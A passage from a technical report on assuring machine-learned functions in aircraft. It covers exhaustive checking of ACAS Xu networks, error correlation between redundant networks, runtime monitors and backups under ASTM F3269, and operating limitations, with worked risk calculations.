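| Inputs the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

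At these speeds, running every valid input once takes less than a minute for the horizontal system and about half an hour for the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues also varied the networks' design. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and making them larger did little to reduce the number of exceptions further.

The guarantee covers only the grid of inputs in the table. The horizontal system's grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, and the system rounds to the nearest one, so an intruder at 40 degrees gets the advice for 36 degrees. The original tables blend the values of neighbouring grid points instead. Developers would need a separate analysis, such as reachability analysis, to show that the system keeps aircraft apart with this rounding.

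An earlier design, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), covers the space between grid points. It divides the inputs into boxes and uses solvers to prove that the network agrees with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof go into the exceptions. The solvers took two to three days to check 304,000 boxes, even with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

### Which European objectives a Safety Net meets

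Christensen and colleagues list eleven objectives from EASA's machine-learning guidance that they consider fulfilled or partly addressed. One is to bound the generalisation error, which they argue is exactly zero because the developers have compared every valid input with the table. Others are to verify the trained model and the installed model against their requirements. Here the table is the requirement, so the comparison covers it completely. The rest concern measured performance, stability, robustness and whether verification is complete.

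The argument is convincing for the trained model at the grid points. It is weaker for stability, because a tiny change in bearing near the border between two grid points can switch the advice from left to right. Developers would have to repeat the comparison for the installed model on the aircraft's computer, since a rounding difference could create an error that is missing from the exceptions. The published timings come from a workstation. A Safety Net also reproduces any mistake in the original table.

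In June 2026, EASA proposed a new version of the guidance that separates bounds derived before training from those checked afterwards. According to Christensen and colleagues, a Safety Net meets the objective for bounds checked after training, but bounds from learning theory are still too loose for large networks.

### Functions with too many inputs to check

Both demonstration systems leave out much of the real problem. The horizontal one fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion inputs for each of the 40 networks, instead of 53,792. If the networks still got 99.65 per cent of inputs right, there would be about 170 million exceptions. Even in the compact format they suggest for the small system, which uses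 13 bytes per exception, these would take 2.2 GB, over four times the memory of the flight management computer.

The method is not feasible for camera images. Even a 16-pixel greyscale image has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, and no table gives the right answer for each. Developers of a sign detector therefore have to accept that some errors will remain and add a safeguard alongside the network to catch them.

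### Two models side by side

A second network can fill this role, as it also does in the level C runway sign reader. The second network lowers *u* if it is right when the first is wrong.

Suppose each network is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 case in 10,000. If not, the chance of a joint failure is this product plus the covariance of the failures, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of software agents, sets out. For two networks with the same error rate *e* and a correlation *r* between their errors:

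P(both wrong) = *e*² + *r* · *e* · (1 − *e*)

With a correlation of 0.1, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 1 case in 900, and nearly all of that comes from the correlation term, 0.00099.

| Correlation between errors | Both networks wrong | Chance that one is wrong when the other is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 900 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 480 | 21% |
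| 0.7 | 1 in 140 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

Two teams can work entirely separately and still produce correlated errors. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this by the difficulty of the inputs. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Suppose the sun is low behind one sign in 50, and each of two networks misreads 23 per cent of those signs and 0.55 per cent of the others. Each network is then wrong 1 per cent of the time overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of lighting, the overall correlation between them is 0.1.

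Developers must also decide what happens when the networks disagree. If either one can trigger the alert, the system misses fewer signs but gives more false alerts. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. A voter can also return "undecided", as in the two-network design tested in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020). With the figures above, the networks would disagree in about one case in 56, and the rest of the system would have to handle those cases.

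### What would justify the lower figure

To claim 1 in 10,000, a developer needs evidence that the correlation is close to zero. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on simulated road scenes and recorded how often each pair made the same errors. If the detectors in each pair have equal error rates, the results imply a correlation of about 0.2 for the least similar pair and 0.7 for two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Giving one detector a second camera view from 30 centimetres to the side resulted in a correlation of about 0.75, which was no better than adding another version of YOLO.

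These detectors got roughly a fifth of the objects wrong, so the results might differ for more accurate ones. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models have more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that better detectors may not fail more independently.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers to see which differences between models made their errors less alike. Changing the dataset had the largest effect, followed by changing the training objective, the architecture, the training settings and the random starting weights. A new architecture is therefore weak evidence of dissimilarity if the second sign detector is trained on the same pictures as the first. Training it on pictures that another team took at other airports and labelled separately would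 be stronger evidence.

Even then, the networks may share a cause of failure outside the training data. Gaps in a specification are a known source of common faults in conventional software, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). If the requirements don't mention signs half hidden by parked trucks, both teams may leave them out. A shared sensor could also cause both networks to fail. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled spikes in sensor data.

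The most direct evidence of whether two networks' errors are correlated is a count of their joint failures on independent test cases. With a correlation of 0.1, the pair would have no joint failures in 1,000 cases about a third of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of independence. In 10,000 cases, the developer would expect about 11 joint failures with that correlation and one if the errors were independent. Using two networks may make the system safer, but it does not reduce the testing needed. Showing a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower with 95 per cent confidence would take 30,000 cases without a joint failure, the same number as for a single network with that target.

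*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the average gain from diverse versions of conventional software at a factor of ten to a hundred. With that gain, two networks that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time would both be wrong together between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times, but the average doesn't show where a particular pair falls. A developer who has no count of joint failures and can point only to different architectures should assume a correlation of at least 0.2 between the networks' failures.

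### Fixed logic around the output

Ordinary code can replace the second network. The European space standards body ECSS (2024) describes a *safety cage* around a learned function, in which fixed rules limit the function's output. On an aircraft that taxis by itself, such code could reject an estimate of the distance from the centreline that jumps by two metres between images a tenth of a second apart, because the aircraft can't move sideways that fast. Rejecting such estimates lowers *u*, and the code could also limit the steering angle, which makes a wrong estimate less harmful.

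Limits cannot catch a wrong output that is within the permitted range. For example, a small disturbance could make the Boeing collision-avoidance network switch from a hard left turn to a hard right turn, both of which were permitted. Tighter limits catch more errors, but they also block some correct outputs, such as a sharp turn to avoid a vehicle.

Fixed logic can also confirm an output. If the system alerts the crew to a No Entry sign only when the airport map also shows one nearby, it will give fewer false alerts. But it will ignore a temporary sign that isn't on the map, and still miss any sign the network misses.

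Simple fixed logic has an advantage over a second network when it comes to the arithmetic. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel that sometimes fails and a second channel so simple that it may have no faults at all. Either channel can make the system safe. They assume the worst, that a faulty second channel fails whenever the complex one does. The chance of system failure is then at most:

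(chance that the complex channel fails) × (chance that the simple channel has any fault)

Engineers may multiply these two numbers because whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the input. If a network is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the simple channel's fixed logic has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the result is 1 in 10,000. This calculation does not assume that the channels fail independently.

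For this to work, the logic must be able to handle every dangerous error the network could make. A limit on steering angle would not be enough, because it lets smaller errors through. The figure is also an average over what engineers believe. If the logic has a fault, every aircraft in the fleet has it, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

The engineers' doubts about the two channels may also be linked. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this problem. Suppose the shared requirements are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and both numbers are 0.1 per cent if they are sound and 1.9 per cent if they are not. Each number still averages 1 per cent, but their product averages about 1 in 5,500, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the doubts were independent.

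### When to remove the learned function

Bezzecchi and colleagues give two reasons for using machine learning in aircraft. Conventional engineering may not readily solve the problem, or machine learning may solve it more efficiently. If neither applies, the learned function adds doubt without benefit, and developers should remove it.

By this test, the networks are unnecessary in both demonstration Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets' memory use with the 4 GiB for ACAS Xu, but the simplified systems have far fewer inputs. A plain table with one byte per input would give the same answers using about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, while the Safety Nets take 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB. A more compact list of exceptions would reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but a table with half a byte per input would take 17 MiB.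 Christensen and colleagues present the systems as a demonstration of the method, and networks could still be worthwhile at full scale, where a plain table for ACAS Xu would take about 48 GB at one byte per input.

It is fair to compare an aircraft that has a sign detector with the same aircraft without one. Suppose crews on their own overlook one No Entry sign in 10,000, and the detector misses one in 50. If these misses are unrelated, crew and detector both miss one sign in 500,000. But if crews come to rely on the alert and overlook one sign in 100, both miss one in 5,000, twice as many as without the detector. Low sun could make this worse by dazzling the crew and the camera at the same time. Removing the detector is the right decision if the developer can't show that crews will keep looking out for signs.

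Sometimes removing part of the function is enough. Automatic braking introduces a new hazard because the system can stop the aircraft when there is no sign. Disconnecting the system from the brakes removes that hazard, and the crew still receives the alert.

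## Reducing the risk with runtime monitors and backup functions

Even if verification misses shortfalls in a learned function, trusted equipment on the aircraft can take over when the function goes wrong. This arrangement, called *runtime assurance*, goes further than fixed logic that rejects or limits an output, because a separate backup takes control. In the risk calculation, it lowers *u*, the chance that nothing else stops the effect of a shortfall.

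### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

A common form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex function does the work most of the time and a simple one that engineers trust stands by. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, cites Sha's 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity" for this architecture. Some military aircraft already fly with something similar. On the US Air Force's F-16s, the pilot has the role of the complex function that nobody can fully verify. An automatic system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the aircraft is clear.

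The standards body ASTM International first published a standard for such arrangements in 2017, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The current version, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes the following sequence:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data. For example, it marks a compass reading above 360 degrees as invalid and checks that independent measurements agree.
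2. The learned function calculates its output, which normally controls the aircraft.
3. A safety monitor continuously compares that output, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a *trigger threshold*.
4. If they exceed the threshold, the monitor selects a backup, and a switch connects the backup in place of the learned function.
5. The backup keeps the aircraft within a wider set of limits, the *predefined bounds*. If it can bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the learned function.

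Runtime assurance has failed if the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, so the threshold has to leave enough room for everything that happens between the first sign of trouble and the end of recovery.

For example, an unmanned aircraft might taxi at 10 metres per second and have to stay within 12 metres of the centreline. If a wrong estimate from its network turns it 6 degrees to one side, it drifts sideways at about 1 metre per second.

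| Step | Time | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor takes readings once a second and needs two to confirm the deviation | up to 2 s | 2 m |
| The switch connects the backup | 0.5 s | 0.5 m |
| The backup brakes to a stop at 2 metres per second squared | 5 s | 2.5 m |
| Total | 7.5 s | 5 m |

The threshold can be at most 7 metres from the centreline. At 20 metres per second, the aircraft would drift twice as fast and take twice as long to stop, so it would drift 15 metres in total. It would cross the bound even if the monitor had reacted at the centreline.

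A threshold closer to the centreline leaves more room but triggers the backup more often when nothing is wrong. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate. They should also prevent *chattering*, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the function and the backup.

### How much a monitor reduces the risk

Suppose a component makes a hazardous error in 1 of 1,000 uses, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of these errors. The monitor raises a false alarm in 1 of 100 uses, and the backup fails 1 time in 10,000 when it takes over.

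| How harm can still occur | Calculation | Chance per use |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses an error | 10⁻³ × 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| The monitor raises a false alarm and the backup fails | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| The monitor catches an error and the backup fails | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The monitor and backup make the system about 90 times safer than the component alone. If each use consisted of reading one sign for the taxiing aircraft's braking system, the remaining risk would meet the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a minor failure condition but would be more than five times the target for a major one.

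A perfect backup would lower the total only to 10⁻⁵. A monitor that caught 99.9 per cent of errors would lower it to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about half of which would come from false alarms. But if the developers reached 99.9 per cent by tightening the threshold, and false alarms rose to 1 in 10 uses, the total would return to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the backup would be in control a tenth of the time.

Neogi and colleagues call this kind of reduction *assurance efficacy*. They define it as how much a given response, within a given runtime assurance architecture, reduces operational risk compared with leaving the same hazard unmitigated. They warn against adding up the reductions for different hazards, because a response that mostly improves a major hazard could have a larger total than one that turns a catastrophic hazard into a major one. They also refuse to rank a response that makes harm less likely against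 one that makes it less severe, and they doubt numerical estimates for systems that exist only as concepts.

### What it takes to claim 99 per cent

To support the 99 per cent, developers need a collection of the component's errors and a count of how many the monitor catches. If it catches all *n* of them, the claim holds with 95 per cent confidence when:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 299

If the monitor misses one, the developers need 473. As in other tests, the errors must be independent and representative of those in service.

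A component that errs once in 1,000 uses takes about 299,000 uses to produce 299 errors. If the developers instead tested the component and monitor together, about 300,000 uses without a missed error would directly support a rate of 10⁻⁵. So if they wait for errors to occur naturally, a monitor saves no more testing than a second network does.

Developers can save time by creating errors, for instance by altering images or planting faults in the network. The 99 per cent figure then applies to created errors, and the developers have to show that these are as hard to catch as natural ones. False alarms are much easier to count, because every ordinary use is a trial.

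### Why the monitor and backup carry the higher assurance level

Suppose a function needs level B because its failure would be hazardous, but the developers can assure its network only to level D. Neogi and colleagues require them to develop both the monitor and the backup to level B, the level the function needs. The monitor's level must also be higher than the network's.

When engineers rely on the monitor to reduce the risk, a fault in it matters as much as the errors it should catch. A 1 per cent chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss every error adds 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ to the expected risk per use and nearly doubles the total. A monitor that compares a position with a limit is simple enough that conventional development can make such a fault very unlikely.

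*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) recommends matching the monitor's level of assurance to the severity of the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. The runtime assurance system must be simpler than the function it watches, must not interfere harmfully with that function, and must keep working in the conditions that make the function fail.

Brat and Pai say developers must still assure the learned function when they use a runtime monitor, because the monitor and the function may interact in ways that nobody foresaw. ASTM instead presents runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual development assurance, which would let developers use a component whose source code is unavailable, or one built for cars. Brat and Pai note that ASTM itself advises against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design.

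The arithmetic supports Brat and Pai. If the component in the example were wrong in 1 of 10 uses, the risk with the same monitor would be 10⁻³ per use, equal to the original component's risk without a monitor.

NASA and the FAA jointly funded the work in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), which applied runtime assurance to the automatic landing of a notional electric aircraft. A more recent report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), is more cautious. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, including an assessment of runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk, and concludes that assurance frameworks and certification processes need significant advances before machine learning can safely enter safety-critical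 systems. It also calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty in models and for more research on real-time monitoring.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can check what goes into the network, what comes out, what happens inside, or what the aircraft does as a result.

| What the monitor watches | Example of a warning sign | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A dark or blurred camera image | Conditions outside the ODD, before the network responds | Errors on images that look normal |
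| Outputs | Runway corners that fit no possible aircraft position | Impossible or inconsistent answers | Wrong answers that are consistent with one another |
| Internal state | Few of the network's runway features are active | Confident answers with no basis in the image | Errors made while the right features are active |
| Aircraft state | The aircraft is drifting towards the runway edge | Dangerous movement, whatever caused it | Errors that leave too little time to recover |

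Choosing what to monitor means trading warning time against certainty. A blurred image gives an early warning, but the network might still have produced a correct output from it. There is less time to act once the aircraft is close to the runway edge, though by then it is certainly in trouble.

### Checking a runway detector's output

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built an output monitor for a network that helps an aircraft work out its position from an image of the runway:

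1. The network locates the four corners of the runway and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate, which indicates how far off it may be.
2. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The software calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's corners.
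4. It divides each difference by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too high, it rejects the image.

Receivers for satellite navigation use the same principle to detect a faulty signal when they have more signals than they need. Here four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six of them, which leaves two to spare. If the predicted standard deviations are right, the chance that a good image exceeds a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1 per cent of good images. (The printed pseudocode compares a probability density instead, which would reject the images that fit best, so a developer should follow the description in the text.)

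The false alarm rate is sensitive to the network's estimates of its uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues found these estimates slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If they are too small by that much, a threshold meant to reject 1 per cent of good images rejects about 4 per cent.

The team trained the network on 10,093 images and validated it on 1,261. The version used in the monitoring tests placed the corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels. To test the monitor, the team shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in every prediction, imitating a mistake the network sometimes makes. Their plot clearly separates the shifted and unshifted cases, but they give no detection rate. The result is good evidence for this kind of error, but it cannot support a claim of 99 per cent for errors in general, because the team repeated a single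 error 1,261 times.

The monitor becomes less able to detect errors in the corners as those errors become more correlated, and it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors at all. Suppose the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size. All four corners are wrong, but they are consistent with each other and place the aircraft a few hundred metres to the side of its true position. A separate position measurement would reveal the mistake.

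### Checking what the network has recognised

Another check is whether the network has recognised a runway at all. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that EASA's guidance also covers monitoring a model's internal picture of the situation, for which few methods exist. Their network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, which they call *atoms*, in these descriptions. Some atoms respond to runway markings and edges, and others to the look of a particular simulator.

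To separate content atoms from style atoms, the team compared images from two simulators and two satellite services. They classed the half of the atoms that were active about equally often in all four sources as content, and the other half as style. Content atoms accounted for about 82 per cent of the network's reliance. A second network, which was not pretrained on general images, had almost the same share, 80 per cent, but its typical error was 3.2 pixels compared with 1.9 for the first, so the share is a poor guide to accuracy. The method can also misclassify atoms if all four sources have something in common, such as clear skies.

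The monitor checks which atoms are active in the parts of the image that the network relied on. If too few of the important ones are active, the image is *out of model scope* and the monitor rejects the network's answer. The simplest published version needs only 34 of the 512 atoms. Its AUROC is 0.96, which means that, given one image with a runway and one without, it scores the image with the runway higher 96 per cent of the time.

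That does not mean the monitor catches 96 per cent of errors. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, a monitor set to reject 1 per cent of good images would catch only about 56 per cent of the images without a runway. To catch 99 per cent, it would have to reject about 44 per cent of the good images.

The test was also easier than real use. The bad images were crops with all four runway corners out of view, so the test covered missing runways but not corners that the network misplaced because of glare. For now, the check makes most sense as an addition to other monitors, which is how Valentin and colleagues present it.

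### NASA's rules for following the centreline

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, combine several kinds of monitor. In their simulation, an unmanned aircraft rolls down a runway with a camera on its wing. A network estimates the distance from the centreline and the direction of travel, and a simple controller steers. The monitor evaluates a list of rules on signals that arrive once a second, including these:

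- The camera image must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred.
- The network's estimates must not stay frozen or jump about.
- An aircraft well to the right of the centreline must not keep pointing further right for more than ten seconds.
- The system may run only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.

The last rule came from simulated runs of about three minutes each. The network had been trained on images taken at 9 am. In the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. Performance dropped after 2 pm, so the permitted period seems to end half an hour too late.

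One of He and Schumann's two networks performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. When dirt covers one of those parts, the monitor switches to the less sensitive network. It uses a conventional backup only if neither network meets the requirements. Switching networks keeps the aircraft moving, but the second network is not a trusted backup in ASTM's sense. Its safety depends on how well the simulator represents the conditions in which each network works.

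The ten-second rule shows why engineers have to work out the timing of each rule. He and Schumann use 40 feet, about 12 metres, as the limit for a safe deviation. An aircraft that drifts sideways at 1 metre per second moves 10 metres before the rule reacts. With the switching and braking times from the earlier example, it needs another 3 metres to stop and ends up beyond the limit. A shorter interval would fix this but cause more false alarms. He and Schumann ignore brief violations to limit these, but they report neither a false alarm rate nor a detection rate.

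### A flight demonstration with two planners

An aircraft-state monitor can respond earlier if it predicts where the aircraft is going. Cofer describes the layout of a collision-avoidance demonstration in which the aerospace company Collins used such a monitor. The test aircraft received the position of an intruding aircraft by radio. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way around the intruder. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, assessed these paths, and passed on one of the plans.

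A monitor of this type needs no information about why a plan is bad. The Marabou analysis found that Boeing's network could fail to turn away from an oncoming intruder. In that case, the predicted paths would come too close together and the monitor could choose the backup's plan. However, the monitor depends on the prediction, and an intruder that turns unexpectedly could make either plan unsafe.

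The test cases included various encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. The abstract of *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), a talk on the flight demonstration, says runtime assurance guarantees the absence of unintended behaviour. That is too strong if it refers to the network, because runtime assurance does not change how the network behaves. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the more careful claim that the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting safety.

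The company had earlier tried the approach on a taxiing aircraft. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the system stayed safe despite defects in its network. Tests with a defective network are useful because they exercise every step from detection to recovery. They are weaker evidence of how many unknown errors the monitor would catch, as are tests with any planted flaw.

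### When the monitor and the network fail together

The main objection to runtime assurance is that a monitor also has verification uncertainty. Its developers may have missed a condition in which it fails, and the network may fail in that same condition.

Suppose half of the component's errors in the worked example occur in low sun, where the monitor catches only half of them. It still catches 99 per cent of the rest. The share it misses is then:

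0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

The remaining risk rises to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per use, which is 23 times the earlier figure and exceeds even the target for a minor failure condition. If the developers collected their 299 errors on overcast days, the monitor could catch all of them, and the developers would see no sign of the problem.

A monitor can be much easier to verify than the function it watches. A network that follows a runway has to interpret millions of pixels, while a monitor that detects when the aircraft is leaving the runway only has to compare a position with a boundary. Engineers can state that requirement precisely and test it almost exhaustively. This is true of aircraft-state monitors but not of the out-of-model-scope check, whose atoms and weights also come from training data. Developers would have to ask the same questions about its data as about the network's.

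Separate sources of information can also make joint failures less likely. He and Schumann's monitor uses satellite navigation as well as the camera, and glare would not affect both in the same way. However, they treat the satellite measurements as unverified. Brat and Pai ask developers to identify everything that the monitor and the function share, which would include a power supply as well as a camera.

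A monitor that tracks the aircraft's movement can protect against errors that nobody anticipated. Engineers can design it if they know where the runway edge is, without predicting whether snow, glare or a parked truck will cause the network to make an error.

These replies are convincing when the danger can be detected from a quantity that a trusted sensor measures, such as height, position or distance to another aircraft. They are much weaker for a function such as reading signs. A missed sign produces no output to check, and the aircraft's movement looks normal until it enters the prohibited area. A monitor with an accurate position and an airport map could raise an alarm, but only for signs on the map. Without such an independent measurement, the developer should estimate the detection rate separately for each condition that causes network errors and weight each rate by the number of errors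 that condition causes.

### No safe backup, or too little time

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, which makes it a good candidate for runtime assurance. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so its backup must fly it without the learned function. When the runway monitor rejects an image, for instance, the aircraft needs another source of position or must abandon the landing. If the approach depends on the camera because satellite navigation has failed, there may be no other source, and low fuel can rule out a second attempt.

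ASTM allows a person to act as the backup, but people take time to respond. In the braking system, an aircraft moving at 30 knots covers more than half of the stopping distance before the pilot reacts, and it would travel another 15 metres if a monitor took an extra second to confirm a problem. In practice, the pilot can serve as a backup only at lower speeds.

Delay is also dangerous in the air. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 60 metres per second each, 1,800 metres apart, will meet in about 15 seconds. If one immediately starts turning at three degrees per second, it moves about 340 metres sideways in that time. If the monitor takes five seconds to reject the network's plan before the turn starts, the aircraft moves only about 150 metres. Collins's approach avoids part of this delay by preparing both plans in advance.

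An aircraft may have several backup functions, none of which is safe in every situation. Neogi and colleagues describe a small drone that can hover, return to its launch point, land at a prepared or an unprepared site, or end the flight immediately. When it approaches a no-fly zone, an early warning makes it hover until the operator decides what to do, and a more urgent alert makes it land at once. Landing at once keeps the drone out of the zone but could endanger people below. The drone's software follows a table that engineers fixed before the flight, so the same warnings always lead to the same response.

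Even this logic took considerable work to verify. The team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases, of which 472 were relevant failure cases. After removing duplicates, they tested the remaining 92, corrected the design errors they found, and retested all 92.

Runtime assurance works only where engineers can trust both the monitor and the backup. ASTM expresses this as an intersection of sets:

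Coverage = (all conditions that some monitor handles) ∩ (all conditions that some backup handles)

If the monitors cover 95 per cent of operation and the backups cover 90 per cent, both are available for between 85 and 90 per cent of it, depending on how the gaps overlap. In the best case, the component runs unprotected in 10 per cent of uses. At one error in 1,000 uses, these unprotected uses add 10⁻⁴ to the risk, about nine times the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ calculated for the protected component. Improving the monitor's detection rate would hardly change the total. ASTM therefore requires designers to ensure that the aircraft uses the arrangement only within its coverage. When the equipment cannot enforce this, the operator must do so through its rules.

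## Reducing the risk by limiting where and how the system is used

An *operating limitation* is a binding restriction on where, when or how crews may use an aircraft function. It mainly lowers *f*, how often flights meet the condition that triggers a shortfall in the learned model. Any shortfall remains, because the limitation does not change the model.

Suppose the developers of a sign detector had few pictures of signs partly covered by snow, and the aircraft meets such signs on 1 flight in 100. A rule that crews must switch the detector off in snow excludes 95 per cent of those flights. The detector then meets snow-covered signs on:

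0.01 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.0005, or 1 flight in 2,000

The risk falls by the same factor of 20 if the detector fails as often on the remaining flights as on the excluded ones. If half of its failures in snow happened on flights the rule doesn't exclude, the risk would only halve. The crew also lose the alert in snow, when signs are hardest to see.

A factor of 20 may not be enough. If the braking system's network always fails in a certain situation, that situation must affect fewer than 1 sign in 5,000 to meet the target for a minor failure condition. If low sun is such a situation and is behind 1 sign in 50, a limit on use would have to exclude 99 per cent of those signs. For a major failure condition, it would have to exclude 99.99 per cent, which few rules that depend on people could achieve.

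The FAA generally does not accept a design in which a single failure combined with an environmental condition would be catastrophic, unless the environmental condition is extremely remote, at about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A condition that still occurs on 1 flight in 2,000 is more than a thousand times too frequent to qualify.

### What a limit can restrict

| Limit on | Example | Who or what can check it | Likely gap |
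|---|---|---|---|
| Airports | Use the sign detector only at airports whose signs were in the tests | Flight planners, from a list | Diversions, new signs |
| Weather | Switch it off in snow or fog | Crews, from reports and forecasts | Forecast errors, local weather |
| Light | Switch it off when the sun is low | A computer, from time and position | Glare reflected from wet taxiways |
| Flight phase | Use a runway detector only in the last two nautical miles | The aircraft, from its position | Position errors |
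| Traffic | Use collision avoidance only below a set traffic density | The aircraft, by counting transmissions | Aircraft that do not transmit |
| Authority | Let the function advise while the pilot decides | Crews, by following procedures | Errors the pilot doesn't notice |

The easiest limits to enforce depend on something the aircraft already measures or can calculate. For example, it can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and position. A fixed range of hours, like the one in He and Schumann's monitor, is a cruder limit because the sun is much lower at 2 pm in December than in June.

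### From a weak test result to a binding rule

Developers usually start setting a limit by sorting test results by condition. If the detector has been tested on only 40 independent approaches in snow and lost no sign, the tests support only the claim that the loss rate in snow is below about 7 per cent. The developers can then collect more data or exclude snow.

To exclude a region where the model is weak, developers have to describe it in terms that a crew or an instrument can recognise. This is easy for some functions. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model whose ODD consists of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, all recorded by the helicopter's sensors. The component can therefore mark its output as invalid when an input is out of range.

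Limiting use is harder for functions that rely on cameras. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, points out that engineers can set limits on position, speed and weather, but that these do not always match the boundaries of the training data. Crews can follow a rule against using the system in snow. A rule against using it on images unlike the training data would be closer to the weakness, but no pilot could apply it.

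The rule then goes into the flight manual. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a large aeroplane's manual to contain any information necessary for safe operation because of the aircraft's design. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), installed equipment can also restrict the kinds of operation and the extremes of temperature and altitude that are allowed. *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* makes the limits binding by forbidding anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual. The authority can also attach conditions to an individual operator's approval, which suits a list of airports that will change as evidence grows.

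### The DLR framework for defining operating domains

EASA asks developers to record operational limitations and assumptions but does not prescribe a format. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Like EASA, they separate the *operational domain* of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learnt component. Limits for crews belong in the operational domain.

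The framework has five steps:

1. Developers describe who will use the system, what for, and what happens outside its intended conditions.
2. They list the operating conditions in a table, grouped into fixed surroundings, weather and other environmental factors, and moving things such as aircraft. Each row has a range of values and is marked "include" or "exclude".
3. They break the system into functions and identify which ones use machine learning.
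4. They derive a second table for the machine-learnt component, adding how often the values occur and which sensor supplies them.
5. They use this table to choose the model's inputs.

"Exclude" means that crews must not operate the system in that condition or must deactivate it. Developers assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect, and they must check this assumption. For example, if a sign detector's table has no row for parked trucks, its developers are assuming that parked trucks do not affect the detector.

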